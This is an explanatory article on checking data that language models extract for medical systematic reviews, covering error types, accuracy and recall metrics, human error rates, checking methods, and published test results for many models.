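# Checking machine-extracted data in evidence reviews against the source papers

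## What data extraction is and what counts as an error

A systematic review finds, selects and combines all the research on one question, using a method set in advance. Doctors and health agencies rely on these reviews when deciding which drugs to prescribe or which vaccines to require. A medical review usually takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* (2026). Part of that time goes into data extraction, which means copying values from each paper, or deriving them from its contents, and entering them in the review's table. A value here is one cell of that table, such as the number of deaths in the treatment group.

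People used to extract all the data by hand. Reviewers now give much of this work to large language models, programs that generate text in response to written instructions. Some of the values the models return are wrong but look just like the correct ones, so somebody has to check them against the papers. Errors missed at this stage tend to stay in the review. In *Chapter 5* of the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that produces health reviews and sets standards for them, Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) warn that peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely detect extraction errors.

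### An invented trial and its row

Suppose a paper describes a trial of an exercise programme for adults with chronic knee pain. The trialists assigned 210 people by chance to the programme or to usual care, and measured their pain on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. The paper has this results table:

| | Exercise | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 106 | 104 |
| Measured at 12 weeks | 100 | 100 |
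| Pain at 6 weeks, mean (standard error) | 39.0 (2.1) | 45.0 (2.2) |
| Pain at 12 weeks, mean (standard error) | 34.0 (2.0) | 42.0 (2.1) |

Elsewhere in the text, the trialists report that 3people in the exercise group and 5 in usual care had a serious adverse event. They give a second 12-week mean for the exercise group, 31.0, which covers only the 82 people who attended most of the sessions. They don't state how many participants were taking opioid painkillers at the start.

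The review's table has one row for each trial. This trial's row has ten cells, set out here in two columns to save width:

| Column of the extraction table | Exercise | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Participants measured at 12 weeks | 100 | 100 |
| Mean pain at 12 weeks | 34.0 | 42.0 |
| Standard deviation at 12 weeks | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Serious adverse events | 3 | 5 |
| Taking opioids at the start | not reported | not reported |

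The trialists reported only standard errors in this paper, so extractors have to calculate the standard deviations rather than copy them. A standard deviation describes how widely individual participants' scores spread around the group's mean. A standard error describes how far that mean would likely move if the trialists repeated the trial with new people, and it shrinks as the group grows. The standard deviation equals the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of people in the group, according to the chapter on effect measures in Cochrane's handbook. For the exercise group, that is 2.0 × √100 = 20.0.

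### From the form to the pooled estimate

Reviewers begin with a form that defines every column, and they test it on a few papers before using it on the rest. To avoid ambiguity, Li, Higgins and Deeks advise that the form offer "not reported" and "cannot tell" instead of allowing blank cells, since a blank could mean that the paper lacks the value or that nobody looked. Extractors should also record where in the paper they found each value. They should enter results as the trialists reported them and convert them in a separate step, preferably by computer, so that the original number is kept. In the knee trial, that means keeping the 2.0 alongside the 20.0.

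Extraction and checking follow, and then synthesis. In a meta-analysis, the reviewers calculate a combined effect from the separate studies, called the pooled estimate. The knee trial contributes a difference of 34.0 − 42.0 = −8.0 points. The standard error of that difference is √(20.0²/100 + 21.0²/100) = 2.9, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −13.7 to −2.3. In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, the pooled estimate is a weighted average of the studies' differences *d*, and more precise studies get more weight:

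$$\text{pooled estimate} = \frac{\sum w_i d_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{SE_i^2}$$

Four of the ten cells therefore affect the result as means or standard deviations, and the two group sizes affect it through the standard error. The opioid cells only describe the participants.

### How a language model fills the row

The paper has to reach the model as text or as images of its pages. Most papers are PDF files, and some older ones are scans with no text in them. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026), Oami, Okada and colleagues ran character recognition software on such files and excluded those whose scans were too poor. In *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis* (2024), researchers gave Claude 2 and GPT-4 selected text from the PDFs. Claude 2 extracted 98.7% of the items correctly,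 and GPT-4 extracted 100%. Some of that accuracy probably comes from the selection, because the models didn't have to find the relevant text themselves.

The reviewers send the model the paper and a prompt, which contains written instructions. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025) recommends giving the model a role and a task, then a list of items with a definition for each. For example, mean age is defined as the average age in years with its standard deviation, to one decimal place, overall and for each treatment group. Gartlehner's sample prompt instructs the model to write "not reported" when it finds nothing and to calculate missing numbers where the data allow. One of the test papers gave only the percentage of men, and Claude worked out the number of women by subtraction.

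The model returns the row in a fixed format that software can read into a table. Reviewers can also require information about each value. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, had three models report the section of the paper each value came from and a confidence level of high, medium or low. Others ask for a supporting quotation, which for the 34.0 would be the 12-week line of the results table.

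### Kinds of error

Each entry below could appear in the exercise column of the knee trial's row.

| Kind of error | Entry | What the paper supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Mean pain 43.0 | 34.0, with the digits swapped |
| Right number, wrong place | Mean pain 39.0 | 34.0; the 39.0 is the 6-week mean |
| Standard error read as standard deviation | Standard deviation 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Omission | Adverse events "not reported" | 3 |
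| Fabricated value | 27 people taking opioids | "Not reported" |
| Defensible difference | Mean pain 31.0 | 34.0 or 31.0, depending on the column's definition |

A wrong number may come from a copying or arithmetic mistake. People make these mistakes too. Gartlehner (2024), in an earlier talk under the same title, lists human errors that include a standard deviation recorded as 1.1 when the paper had 11.1. A number can also be copied correctly from the wrong place, such as another group, time point, outcome or set of participants. This error is harder to spot because anyone who searches the paper for the number will find it. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 on orthopaedic papers and found that the models often attached a surgical technique to the wrong operation, confusing a patient's original surgery with the later one to revise it.

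Reading a standard error as a standard deviation is the same sort of misplacement, but it is listed separately because it can badly distort a result. If both groups' standard errors are entered in the standard deviation column for the knee trial, the standard error of the difference falls from 2.9 to 0.29. The confidence interval narrows to between −8.6 and −7.4, and the trial gets 100 times its proper weight. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* (Kanellopoulou, Dwan and Richardson, 2025) lists this confusion among the most common data entry errors. Cochrane calls it "particularly misleading" and notes that trialists sometimes mix up the two terms in their own papers. When they do, data copied faithfully from the paper are still wrong.

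Omissions are the most common machine error in several tallies. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak classified 87.8% of the errors in their test as missing fields. An omission can also be partial. In the orthopaedic test, GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 most often erred by leaving out a minor detail, such as the range that belonged with an average.

A fabricated value, often called a hallucination, has no basis in the paper. Oami and colleagues found few of them compared with missing and incorrect values. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak use the term more broadly. They label every wrong entry "hallucinated", including a control group's size given as 32 when it was 17, and even correct numbers with the wrong unit. The 43.0 in the table above is a hallucination by their definition but only an incorrect value by the narrower one.

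The 31.0 is not clearly an error, because the column heading is "mean pain at 12 weeks" and the paper contains two such means. Gartlehner describes a comparison of two extraction teams in which the adjudicators could rule that neither team was incorrect, for instance when one had taken the results for everyone as originally assigned and the other had taken the results for those who followed the treatment plan. Such cases are common. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (2026), researchers repeated the extraction of 40 study results and found 27 discrepancies with the original reviewers. They attributed only 3 to reviewer error, 7 to reading numbers off plots, 7 to reviews that had not fully specified which result to select, and most of the rest to trivial software differences.

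The reported error rate can change a good deal depending on whether differences in data selection count as errors. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* (2013) compares three reviews of hip replacement that drew on the same eight studies, and separates inaccuracies from differences in selection. Inaccuracies alone never exceeded 17%, but Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, summarise the same comparison as an error rate of 8% to 42%.

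Any of these entries can be a silent error, which is a wrong or missing value that the system presents exactly as it presents correct ones. The 2.0 in the standard deviation column looks ordinary, and a model could support it with a real quotation from the results table. "Not reported" is false in the adverse events cell and true in the opioid cell, but it looks the same in both.

### Accuracy, recall and precision

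To measure errors, researchers need a reference standard, the set of values they treat as correct. It usually comes from careful human extraction, which also contains mistakes. In *Data Extraction for Evidence Synthesis Using a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner, Kahwati and colleagues (2023) scored Claude 2 on 160 items from ten trial papers. They first had to correct 21 minor errors in the human reference data.

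Take an extraction table of 100 cells. The papers contain a value for 90 of them and nothing for the other 10. A model fills the table like this:

| Model's entry | Value is in the paper | Value is not in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 60 | – |
| Wrong value | 2 | – |
| Fabricated value | – | 1 |
| "Not reported" | 28 | 9 |
| Total | 90 | 10 |

Accuracy is the share of all cells that are right, including those correctly marked "not reported": (60 + 9) / 100 = 69%. Sensitivity, which most of this literature calls recall, is the share of available values that the model extracted correctly: 60 / 90 = 66.7%. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of values the model entered that are correct: 60 / (60 + 2 + 1) = 95.2%.

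So a reader who checks only the filled cells will find about 19 in 20 correct but won't see that 28 available values are missing. In a more extreme case, a model that entered one correct value and wrote "not reported" in the other 99 cells would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 1.1%. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak reported a less extreme gap in April 2025. For statistical results, the three models they tested had recall between 0.21 and 0.76, depending on the model and the prompt, with precision typically above 0.75.

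Not all published figures use these formulas. Gartlehner and colleagues lower precision only when the model supplies a value that the paper lacks, and they count a wrong value as a failure to find the right one. On the 100-cell table, their method would give a precision of 60 / (60 + 1) = 98.4%, with recall unchanged. In their own data, Claude 2 made six errors, one of which included made-up figures for a treatment group. The formula still gives a precision of 100%, because the paper did contain the true figures.

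The threshold for "correct" also varies. For descriptive items such as eligibility criteria, Oami and colleagues recorded no error if the model captured roughly 80% or more of the information. Gartlehner and colleagues counted a wrong mean and a wrong standard deviation in the same item as one error, whereas in the knee trial's row they would count as two. Accuracies of 90% in one study and 95% in another may therefore not be directly comparable.

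### Four ways of checking

In double extraction, two people independently extract data from the same paper and then resolve any differences between their entries. Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies*, a list of standards for its reviewers, makes this mandatory for outcome data and highly desirable for study characteristics. Li, Higgins and Deeks advise keeping each person's original entries as well as the agreed ones, so the team can see how often the two disagreed.

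Verification takes less work. One person compares an extracted value, which may come from a colleague or a model, with the paper. For the knee trial, the checker would see 34.0, open the paper and look for that number.

In blind re-extraction, the checker gets the paper and the column's definition but not the first answer, extracts the value, and then compares the two answers. Unlike double extraction, this method can be used on a single cell and on a first answer produced by a machine. A verifier shown 31.0 could find it in the paper and accept it, whereas a blind re-extractor might well arrive at 34.0. The disagreement would show that the column's definition is incomplete.

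A spot check applies verification or blind re-extraction to only a sample of the values. The errors it can find depend on which cells are sampled. In the 100-cell table, all 28 omissions are among the 37 cells marked "not reported", so a sample drawn only from the filled cells would miss all of them.

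## How often people make extraction errors, and what a second person adds

People also make extraction errors, so a model's error rate is hard to interpret without the human rate for comparison. Researchers have measured the human rate in two main ways. Some re-extract the data behind published reviews and count the mismatches. Others give the same papers to many people and compare their answers with each other or with a reference standard.

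### Errors in published reviews

In 2007 Gøtzsche and colleagues checked 27 published meta-analyses by re-extracting the data from two randomly chosen trials in each. All 27 reported a standardised mean difference, the difference between two groups' means divided by their standard deviation. Reviewers use it to combine trials that measured the same thing on different scales. For the knee trial, it is −8.0 / 20.5 = −0.39.

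In 17 of the meta-analyses (63%), at least one of the two trials had an error. Many errors were small. Only 10 of the 27 meta-analyses had a trial result that was off by more than 0.1, according to *Disagreements in meta-analyses using outcomes measured on continuous or rating scales* (Tendal, Higgins and colleagues, 2009), a later paper that Gøtzsche co-wrote. An error of 0.1 would be about 2 points out of 100 on the knee trial's pain scale. The team then re-extracted every trial in those 10 meta-analyses and found that 7 of the meta-analyses were wrong. In two, a statistically significant difference appeared or disappeared, and another ended in a retraction.

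Jones and colleagues (2005) had a statistician check reviews from a single Cochrane group. Two other papers report the results differently. Mathes and colleagues, whose 2017 review covers six studies of human extraction, report errors in half of 42 reviews, while Tendal and colleagues report errors in 20 of 34, or 59%. Both figures probably refer to the same 20 reviews, since 20 of 42 is 48%. About 23% of the errors were misinterpretations, such as taking a standard error for a standard deviation. Jones and colleagues stated that every error changed a summary result and none changed a review's conclusions, but they gave no figures showing how large the changes were.

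In the largest check, *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (2022), Xu, Yu and colleagues went back to the original sources for 10,386 trials in 201 reviews of side effects. Each trial contributed four counts: the number of participants in each of two groups, and the number in each group who had the side effect. For 17.0% of the trials, the review's counts didn't match the sources. One review recorded 482 people with heart failure in a treatment group where the trialists had reported 68. The 482 was the number who had stopped treatment because of toxicity.

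Xu and colleagues were able to recalculate 288 of the meta-analyses with corrected data. The effect changed direction in 10 of them, and 19 gained or lost statistical significance. Most pooled results therefore kept their direction and significance, but side effects are often rare, so miscounting one or two people can matter a good deal.

The three hip replacement reviews described in the previous section show how such errors arise. Most of the errors identified in *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* come from one trial, whose results appeared in two papers. Both papers gave outcomes only as percentages, and only the later one gave the number of people in each group. One review team missed the later paper and worked out its own group sizes. Another team found it but swapped the two groups' sizes.

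Most pooled results changed little, because the proportions of events stayed roughly right. The relative risk of death within a year (the risk with one operation divided by the risk with the other) was 0.85, 0.87 or 0.80, depending on the review. Repeat surgery was an exception. When the analysis included that one trial's 13-year results, the relative risk was 0.33 with one team's data (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.64) and 0.47 with another's (0.22 to 1.01). Only the first interval excludes 1, which would mean no difference between the operations. Mathes and colleagues describe the differences as ranging from 0.01 to 0.05, but that range doesn't cover the difference for repeat surgery.

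### Many people, the same papers

Horton and colleagues (2010) asked people with different amounts of experience to extract data from three studies of insomnia treatment. The median error rate was between 24% and 28% in every group, whether experience meant years of review work, number of extractions or both. Wrong entries were slightly more common than omissions. People who had done the fewest extractions took 200 minutes on average, compared with 163 for those who had done the most. Pooled estimates for five outcomes didn't differ significantly between the groups.

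In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023) found more errors and a clearer benefit from experience. In their trial, 99 postgraduate students in China extracted the same four counts that Xu and colleagues had checked, from 10 drug trials and 10 trials of fracture surgery. Working alone, the students got 35% of the cells wrong: 29% for those with experience and 39% for those without. The papers were in English, which was not the students' first language, so an experienced team would probably do better.

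The kind of data may explain why experience mattered in one study and not the other. E, Saldanha and colleagues, in *Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?*, classed people as experienced if they had authored at least three published reviews. Experienced people made errors on 19% of all items and the others on 21%, but for outcomes and results the experienced group had about half the odds of an error. Zhu's students extracted only outcome counts, while Horton's participants also extracted other data.

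Tendal and colleagues measured disagreement instead of error. Five experienced methodologists and five PhD students spent a week in separate rooms extracting data from 45 trials in 10 Cochrane reviews. The extractors had each review's protocol, its advance plan, with the relevant outcome highlighted. The researchers then compared every pair of extractors. A pair agreed if their standardised mean differences and confidence intervals were within 0.1 of each other. In the knee trial, choosing a 12-week mean of 31.0 instead of 34.0 would cause a disagreement, because it would move the standardised mean difference from −0.39 to −0.54 if the standard deviations stayed the same.

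Pairs of people agreed on 53% of trials and 31% of meta-analyses, and the ten people never all agreed on a pooled estimate. The median gap between two people's pooled estimates was 0.22. One in ten gaps was 1 or more, and a gap of 1 is about twice the effect of inhaled steroids on asthma symptoms. Of the ten people's 100 pooled estimates, 14 led to a different conclusion from the published review's. Seven lost statistical significance and three gained it. The other four, all from one meta-analysis of two trials, favoured the opposite treatment.

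Pairs of extractors disagreed on 41 of the 45 trials, but plain mistakes accounted for only a small part of this. In 15 of those trials, they had picked or combined different treatment or control groups, and in 9 they had picked different time points. Extractors misread or mistyped data in 4 trials and used a standard error in place of a standard deviation in 2. The protocols left many choices to the extractors, since none named a preferred measurement scale and only three specified a time point. These figures overstate the variation that would reach publication, because the extractors never met to settle their differences and in a real review they would have.

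### Why the rates run from under 10% to over 50%

Much of the spread comes from the unit that researchers count. If each trial has a probability *p* of containing an error, and errors occur independently, the chance that a meta-analysis of *n* trials contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

In the data of Xu and colleagues, *p* is 0.17 and the average meta-analysis has 12.5 trials, so about 90% of meta-analyses would be expected to contain an error. The actual figure was 66.8%, partly because errors cluster in some meta-analyses and partly because meta-analyses vary in size. Of whole reviews, 85.1% had at least one error. The extractors' accuracy is the same whether errors are counted by trial (17%), by meta-analysis (66.8%) or by review (85.1%).

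| Study | Whose work | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* | Published reviews | Cells that match nothing in the papers | 8–17% |
| Xu and colleagues | Published reviews | Trials with a mismatch | 17% |
| Horton and colleagues | One person | Items with any discrepancy | 24–28% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One person | Wrong cells | 35% |
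| Jones and colleagues | Published reviews | Reviews with any error | 48% or 59% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One person | Trials with at least one wrong cell | 60–65% |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | Published reviews | Meta-analyses with an error in either of two trials | 63% |

Error rates also depend on how strictly researchers define an error. Horton and colleagues counted "any small discrepancy from the reference standard", whereas Gøtzsche and colleagues' figure falls from 63% to 37% with a threshold of 0.1. Researchers also treat unclear cases differently. Zhu and colleagues accepted a count whether it covered everyone as originally assigned or only those who followed the treatment plan. Xu and colleagues counted a number as an error if they couldn't trace it to any source, even though it might have been right. These untraceable numbers, which mostly involved outcomes with unclear definitions,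 made up 30% of their errors.

Error rates also vary by data field. Extractors rarely make mistakes on a study's country or the number of people enrolled, but they make more on eligibility criteria and can make even more on outcome data. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* cites earlier research with error rates as high as 77% for outcomes. A model's score on a whole table therefore shouldn't be compared with a human score for outcomes alone.

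### Verification against double extraction

*Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, by Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues, describes a direct test of double extraction against verification, which they published in full in 2006. Two pairs of reviewers worked on 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. One pair used double extraction. In the other, one person extracted the data and the other verified them, which the researchers called "single data extraction" although it involved two people. The four reviewers alternated between extracting and verifying. For the reference standard, one reviewer extracted the data and an experienced statistician verified them.

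Zhu and colleagues found that double extraction left errors in 14.5% of items, compared with 17.7% for verification. This difference was statistically significant, but the study had only four reviewers, so their individual skills may partly explain it. Double extraction took 49 minutes longer on average. Neither method produced pooled estimates that differed significantly from the reference in the six meta-analyses tested.

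Mathes and colleagues later cited this result as a 21.7% difference in errors, but they call it a "relative difference" under their tables and a "risk difference" in their text. It is the relative difference, as Buscemi and colleagues originally reported. The risk difference is one error rate minus the other, or 17.7 − 14.5 = 3.2 percentage points. Dividing 3.2 by the lower rate, 14.5, gives the relative difference of about 22%.

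The next sentence of their text contains a similar slip, giving a "risk difference" of 52.9% for inaccurate entries alone. Mathes and colleagues also report that the two methods agreed on only 28% of items. If both error rates cover the same items, the methods must have agreed on at least 68%, so 28% is more likely the rate of disagreement. One author had extracted these data and another had verified them.

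*Methodological Standards for Conducting High-Quality Systematic Reviews*, a guide to review methods, also gives the figure without its context, warning that relying on a single extractor can lead to 21% more errors than double extraction. In the comparison behind the figure, a second person verified the single extractor's work, but the guide leaves this out. A reader would therefore take 21% as the benefit of having a second person at all, rather than the difference between two ways of using one.

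A larger randomised trial found a smaller difference. Li, Saldanha and colleagues (2019), in *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency*, tested the Data Abstraction Assistant, software that links each extracted item to its location in the paper. They recruited 26 pairs of extractors, and each pair handled six papers, two by each of three methods: verification with the software, ordinary verification, and double extraction. An early report on the trial by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, adds that the papers came from four reviews and that the forms had a median of 121 items per paper. The investigators counted omissions and wrong entries as errors, and two of them supplied the reference answers.

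The error rates were 17% for verification with the software, 16% for ordinary verification and 15% for double extraction. Verification with the software took 20 minutes longer per paper than ordinary verification and 46 minutes less than double extraction. Double extraction therefore took about an hour longer per paper than ordinary verification, and it removed roughly one more error on a form of 121 items. Li, Saldanha and colleagues concluded that independent extraction may only be necessary for complex items. Mathes and colleagues suggest reserving it for the data that a review's conclusions depend on, such as the main outcomes.

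Neither trial tested one person working unchecked, so neither can show how much a second person adds. A study by Zhu and colleagues comes closer. After working alone, 86 of the students formed 43 pairs, compared their entries and discussed each disagreement until they agreed. The share of wrong cells fell from 35% to 22%. Some of that improvement may have come from rereading, because the study had no comparison group of students who rechecked their own work alone. Even so, the fall of about 13 percentage points is much larger than the 1 to 3 point difference between double extraction and verification.

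### Errors that two people share

Two people should catch more errors than they did in these trials. If two students each get 35% of cells wrong independently, both will be wrong on 12% of cells (0.35 × 0.35). Every other error produces a disagreement, which they could then settle correctly by looking at the paper. The pairs in the trial had 22% of cells wrong, so either they made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, or they sometimes settled on the wrong answer.

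One kind of error, entering correct numbers under the wrong group, didn't decline after the discussion. It affected about 10% of trials before and nearly 13% afterwards, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the students concentrated on whether a number was right and overlooked which group it belonged to.

An inconsistency in the source paper can mislead both the extractor and the verifier. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* includes a table that puts the differences in data selection for repeat surgery at 25% for one review and 21% for another, which matches the underlying counts of 6 and 5 out of 24. The text swaps the two percentages. Mathes and colleagues copied the version in the text. Their verifier, looking for 21% and 25% in the paper, could have found both numbers in a sentence that appeared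 to support the entry.

Two extractors can also agree because they fill a gap in the paper the same way. Xu and colleagues found reviewers entering zero events for side effects that the trialists had never mentioned. If both extractors assume that an unmentioned side effect didn't occur, they will enter the same unsupported zero, and comparing their forms won't reveal it. Of the 201 reviews Xu and colleagues examined, 83% stated that two people had extracted the data.

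Tendal and colleagues describe a trial published without standard deviations. All five PhD students excluded it. The five methodologists each estimated the missing value differently, and their results ranged from −1.82 to 0.34, though one also used a different time point. Any two of the students would have agreed with each other, so the review would have lost the trial with no discrepancy to prompt a discussion.

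## How accurate machine extraction is without a human check

In evaluations from 2025 and 2026, the accuracy of unchecked machine extraction ranged from 28% to 98%. Part of the spread comes from differences between the models, which range from early 2024 releases to the leading models of 2026. Much of the rest comes from differences in what the testers asked for and how they marked the answers. Some testers evaluated systems they had built themselves, and this section covers those results first.

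### Developers' own tests

otto-SR is a workflow in which language models select the studies for a review and extract their data. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, its developers report that it got 93.1% of values right, compared with 79.7% for graduate-level researchers. They used 4,495 values from 495 studies in seven published reviews. The human error rate of 20.3% is believable, since the studies in the previous section found rates of about 15% to 35%, depending on the data and on whether a second person took part. Cao, in a 2026 conference abstract with the same title, calls the result "superhuman performance" but doesn't name the model behind it. The test covered only about nine values per study, whereas the forms in the Data Abstraction Assistant trial had a median of 121 items per paper.

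The developers also used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews, and statistical significance changed in three of them. Two people had checked the data behind those results, a step Cao's abstract doesn't mention, so the results don't show how well otto-SR performs on its own.

The highest accuracy figures come from Kasireddy, Chow and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*. They built an extraction system on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refined it on seven cancer papers, and tested it on 20 other papers from the same four reviews. The system extracted 117,889 values across 106 variables, with a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 96.6%. It took 4.5 minutes per paper, or 64.5 minutes with human verification, compared with about 240 minutes for a person using traditional methods.

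If the counted values all came from the 20 test papers, each paper supplied about 5,900, and a person extracting by hand would have entered nearly 25 a minute for four hours. The total therefore probably includes many values that repeat down a table, such as the name of a treatment beside each of its results. Repeated entries are easy to get right, so they would raise both precision and recall.

Developers don't always report high scores. One open-source system uses OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions taken from a review's protocol and extraction manual. In its developers' tests on samples from 290 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, it got about 72% of values right. On five newer insomnia trials, GPT-4o was 61.6% accurate, while o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, reached 75.3% with the same prompts.

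### Independent tests

In the spring of 2024, Oami and colleagues had three models extract data from 36 sepsis studies. Claude 3 Sonnet was the most accurate on clinical outcomes such as deaths, with 80.7% of cells free of error, followed by GPT-4o with 64.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 27.8%. Gemini's figure rose to 63.0% when they told it to look for problems in its own answer and improve it, so its low first score partly reflects the instructions.

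Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, at Massey University in New Zealand, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o mini on 58 trials from six meta-analyses on high blood pressure, diabetes and orthopaedics. GPT-4o mini, which they chose partly to see how a small, cheap model would do, had the lowest recall for statistical results, sometimes below 0.2.

*Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (health economics and outcomes research), by Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), tested the extraction feature of Nested Knowledge, a commercial review platform. The test used papers about the costs of treating metastatic pancreatic cancer. Mean accuracy was 72.9%, ranging from 57.7% to 88.5% across papers. The published percentages are consistent with 17 papers of 78 items each, or about 1,300 values. The drug company Astellas paid for the study, but neither it nor the consultancy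 involved makes the platform.

Elicit is a commercial research assistant that also runs on language models. Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues tested it in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, on papers from seven reviews in the environmental and life sciences. It extracted 86.6% of 536 values from 56 papers correctly. The test left out the numbers that go into a meta-analysis, because the team's subscription couldn't extract data from tables or figures. Elicit's maker gave the team temporary free accounts but had no part in designing the study.

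| System | Tested by | Papers and values | Reference standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | Developers | 495 studies, 4,495 values | Published reviews' data after blinded adjudication | 93.1% correct |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Developers | 20 papers, 117,889 values | Human extraction | Precision 98.2%, recall 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | Developers | Samples from 290 insomnia trials | The published review's data | About 72% correct |
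| o3 | Developers | 5 insomnia trials | Double extraction | 75.3% correct |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Independent | 36 sepsis studies, 208 outcome cells | Guideline team's data, corrected during scoring | 80.7% correct |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, GPT-4o mini | Independent | 58 trials | Fresh extraction, checked by two people | Recall 21–76% for statistical results |
| Nested Knowledge | Independent | 17 papers, about 1,300 values | A human-only review's table | 72.9% correct |
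| Elicit | Independent | 56 papers, 536 values | Seven reviews' data plus new double extraction, corrected during scoring | 86.6% correct |

### Newer models

AI companies have since replaced every model named in the table. Tests of newer models mostly give accuracy figures between 85% and 93%. *Automating data extraction in meta-research* compares five models on papers in network psychometrics, a field that treats psychological traits as networks of connected symptoms or attitudes. Claude Opus 4.6 got 91.3% of 772 graded answers right. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, got 90.6%, GPT-5.2 got 88.7%, and GPT-5 mini got 79.6%.

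The orthopaedic study described in the first section tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 384 values from eight papers. GPT-5.2 was fully correct on 328 values (85.4%) and Gemini on 326 (84.9%), according to the counts in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026).

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports how well seven models, including GPT-5.5, extracted data from 18 papers on how calcium binds to troponin, a muscle protein. Researchers gave each model a detailed prompt written by an expert and repeated every extraction five times. The top three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored 92.6% on average, and the other four scored 86.4%. On one paper from 1997, the average across models was 75.5%, so a good overall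 score can hide a paper that most models handle badly.

These companies have since released newer models, and the newest may well do better. Switching to o3 raised accuracy by nearly 14 percentage points with the same prompts and papers. But an upgrade doesn't guarantee improvement. Elicit made a "high accuracy" mode the default for all users while Lagisz and colleagues were working on their study. When they reran the same prompts on the same papers, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.1%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

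### Why 73% and 98% can both be correct

The open-source GPT-4o system's developers also ran it on the ten trials that Gartlehner and colleagues had used to test Claude 2. When GPT-4o extracted all the variables at once, it got 84.4% of them right. When the developers had it extract four variables at a time and then asked again, one by one, about any it had left empty, accuracy rose to 96.3%, the same as Claude 2's.

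On the insomnia trials, that method cut accuracy from 72.3% to 54.9%. Many cells there should have stayed empty, but after the repeated questions GPT-4o left only 2.8% of them blank. Gartlehner's ten papers contained nearly every item on the form, so a model that always gave an answer made few errors by doing so. The same model and method scored 55% on the insomnia trials and 96% on Gartlehner's papers, partly because the correct table for the insomnia trials had a larger share of empty cells.

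Measured accuracy depends just as much on whether omissions count as errors. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 888 papers about automating literature reviews. One task was to list the evaluation results each paper reported. Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, had the highest precision, 0.92, but its recall was only 0.01.

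Measured accuracy depends on whether partly correct answers count as correct. In the orthopaedic test, an average without its range counted as partly correct. Counting such answers as correct would raise GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85.4% to 93.5% and Gemini's from 84.9% to 94.5%. Lagisz and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a 2025 test of Elicit by Bianchi and colleagues on 20 trials. About 4% of the extractions clearly departed from the human ones, and another 46% were valid but lacked important details. Elicit's accuracy was therefore about 96% if the incomplete extractions count as correct and about 50% if they don't.

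Researchers can also unintentionally raise a score by adjusting prompts on the same papers they use for testing. Lagisz and colleagues used separate papers for the two steps. For each review, they rewrote their prompts up to five times on eight papers, aiming for at least seven correct answers out of eight. Of the 90 variables they tried, 70 reached that standard, but only 48 of those reached it again on eight new papers per review. They did not retest the 20 variables that fell short in the first round, so the 86.6% covers only variables that Elicit had already handled well.

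Kasireddy and colleagues also tested on separate papers, but these came from the same four reviews, so their result applies more to extending an existing cancer review than to starting one on a new subject.

A prompt can also be too vague. The Massey researchers' basic prompt asked for outcome data without naming the outcomes. When they listed the outcomes each meta-analysis needed, such as bone density at the hip and spine, recall rose by an average of 14.8 percentage points and precision fell by 0.8. So some of the omissions in that benchmark were values the researchers had not clearly asked for. Telling the models to review their own answers added only 1.8 points.

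Measured accuracy also depends on who does the marking. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak had Gemini, one of the three models under test, compare every extracted value with the reference, without information about which model had produced it. Two people then marked 900 of the same values without seeing Gemini's decisions, and Gemini's labels agreed with theirs 96.1% of the time. That is close enough for comparing recall of 0.2 with recall of 0.7, but not for separating two models a percentage point or two apart. In the orthopaedic test, one surgical resident, who had also finalised the reference data, graded all the answers and knew they came from the models.

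### Which fields are easy and which are hard

Most evaluations found that models do better on descriptions of a study than on its numerical results.

| Test | Descriptive fields | Numerical fields |
|---|---|---|
| Oami and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| Oami and colleagues, GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| Oami and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 27.8% |
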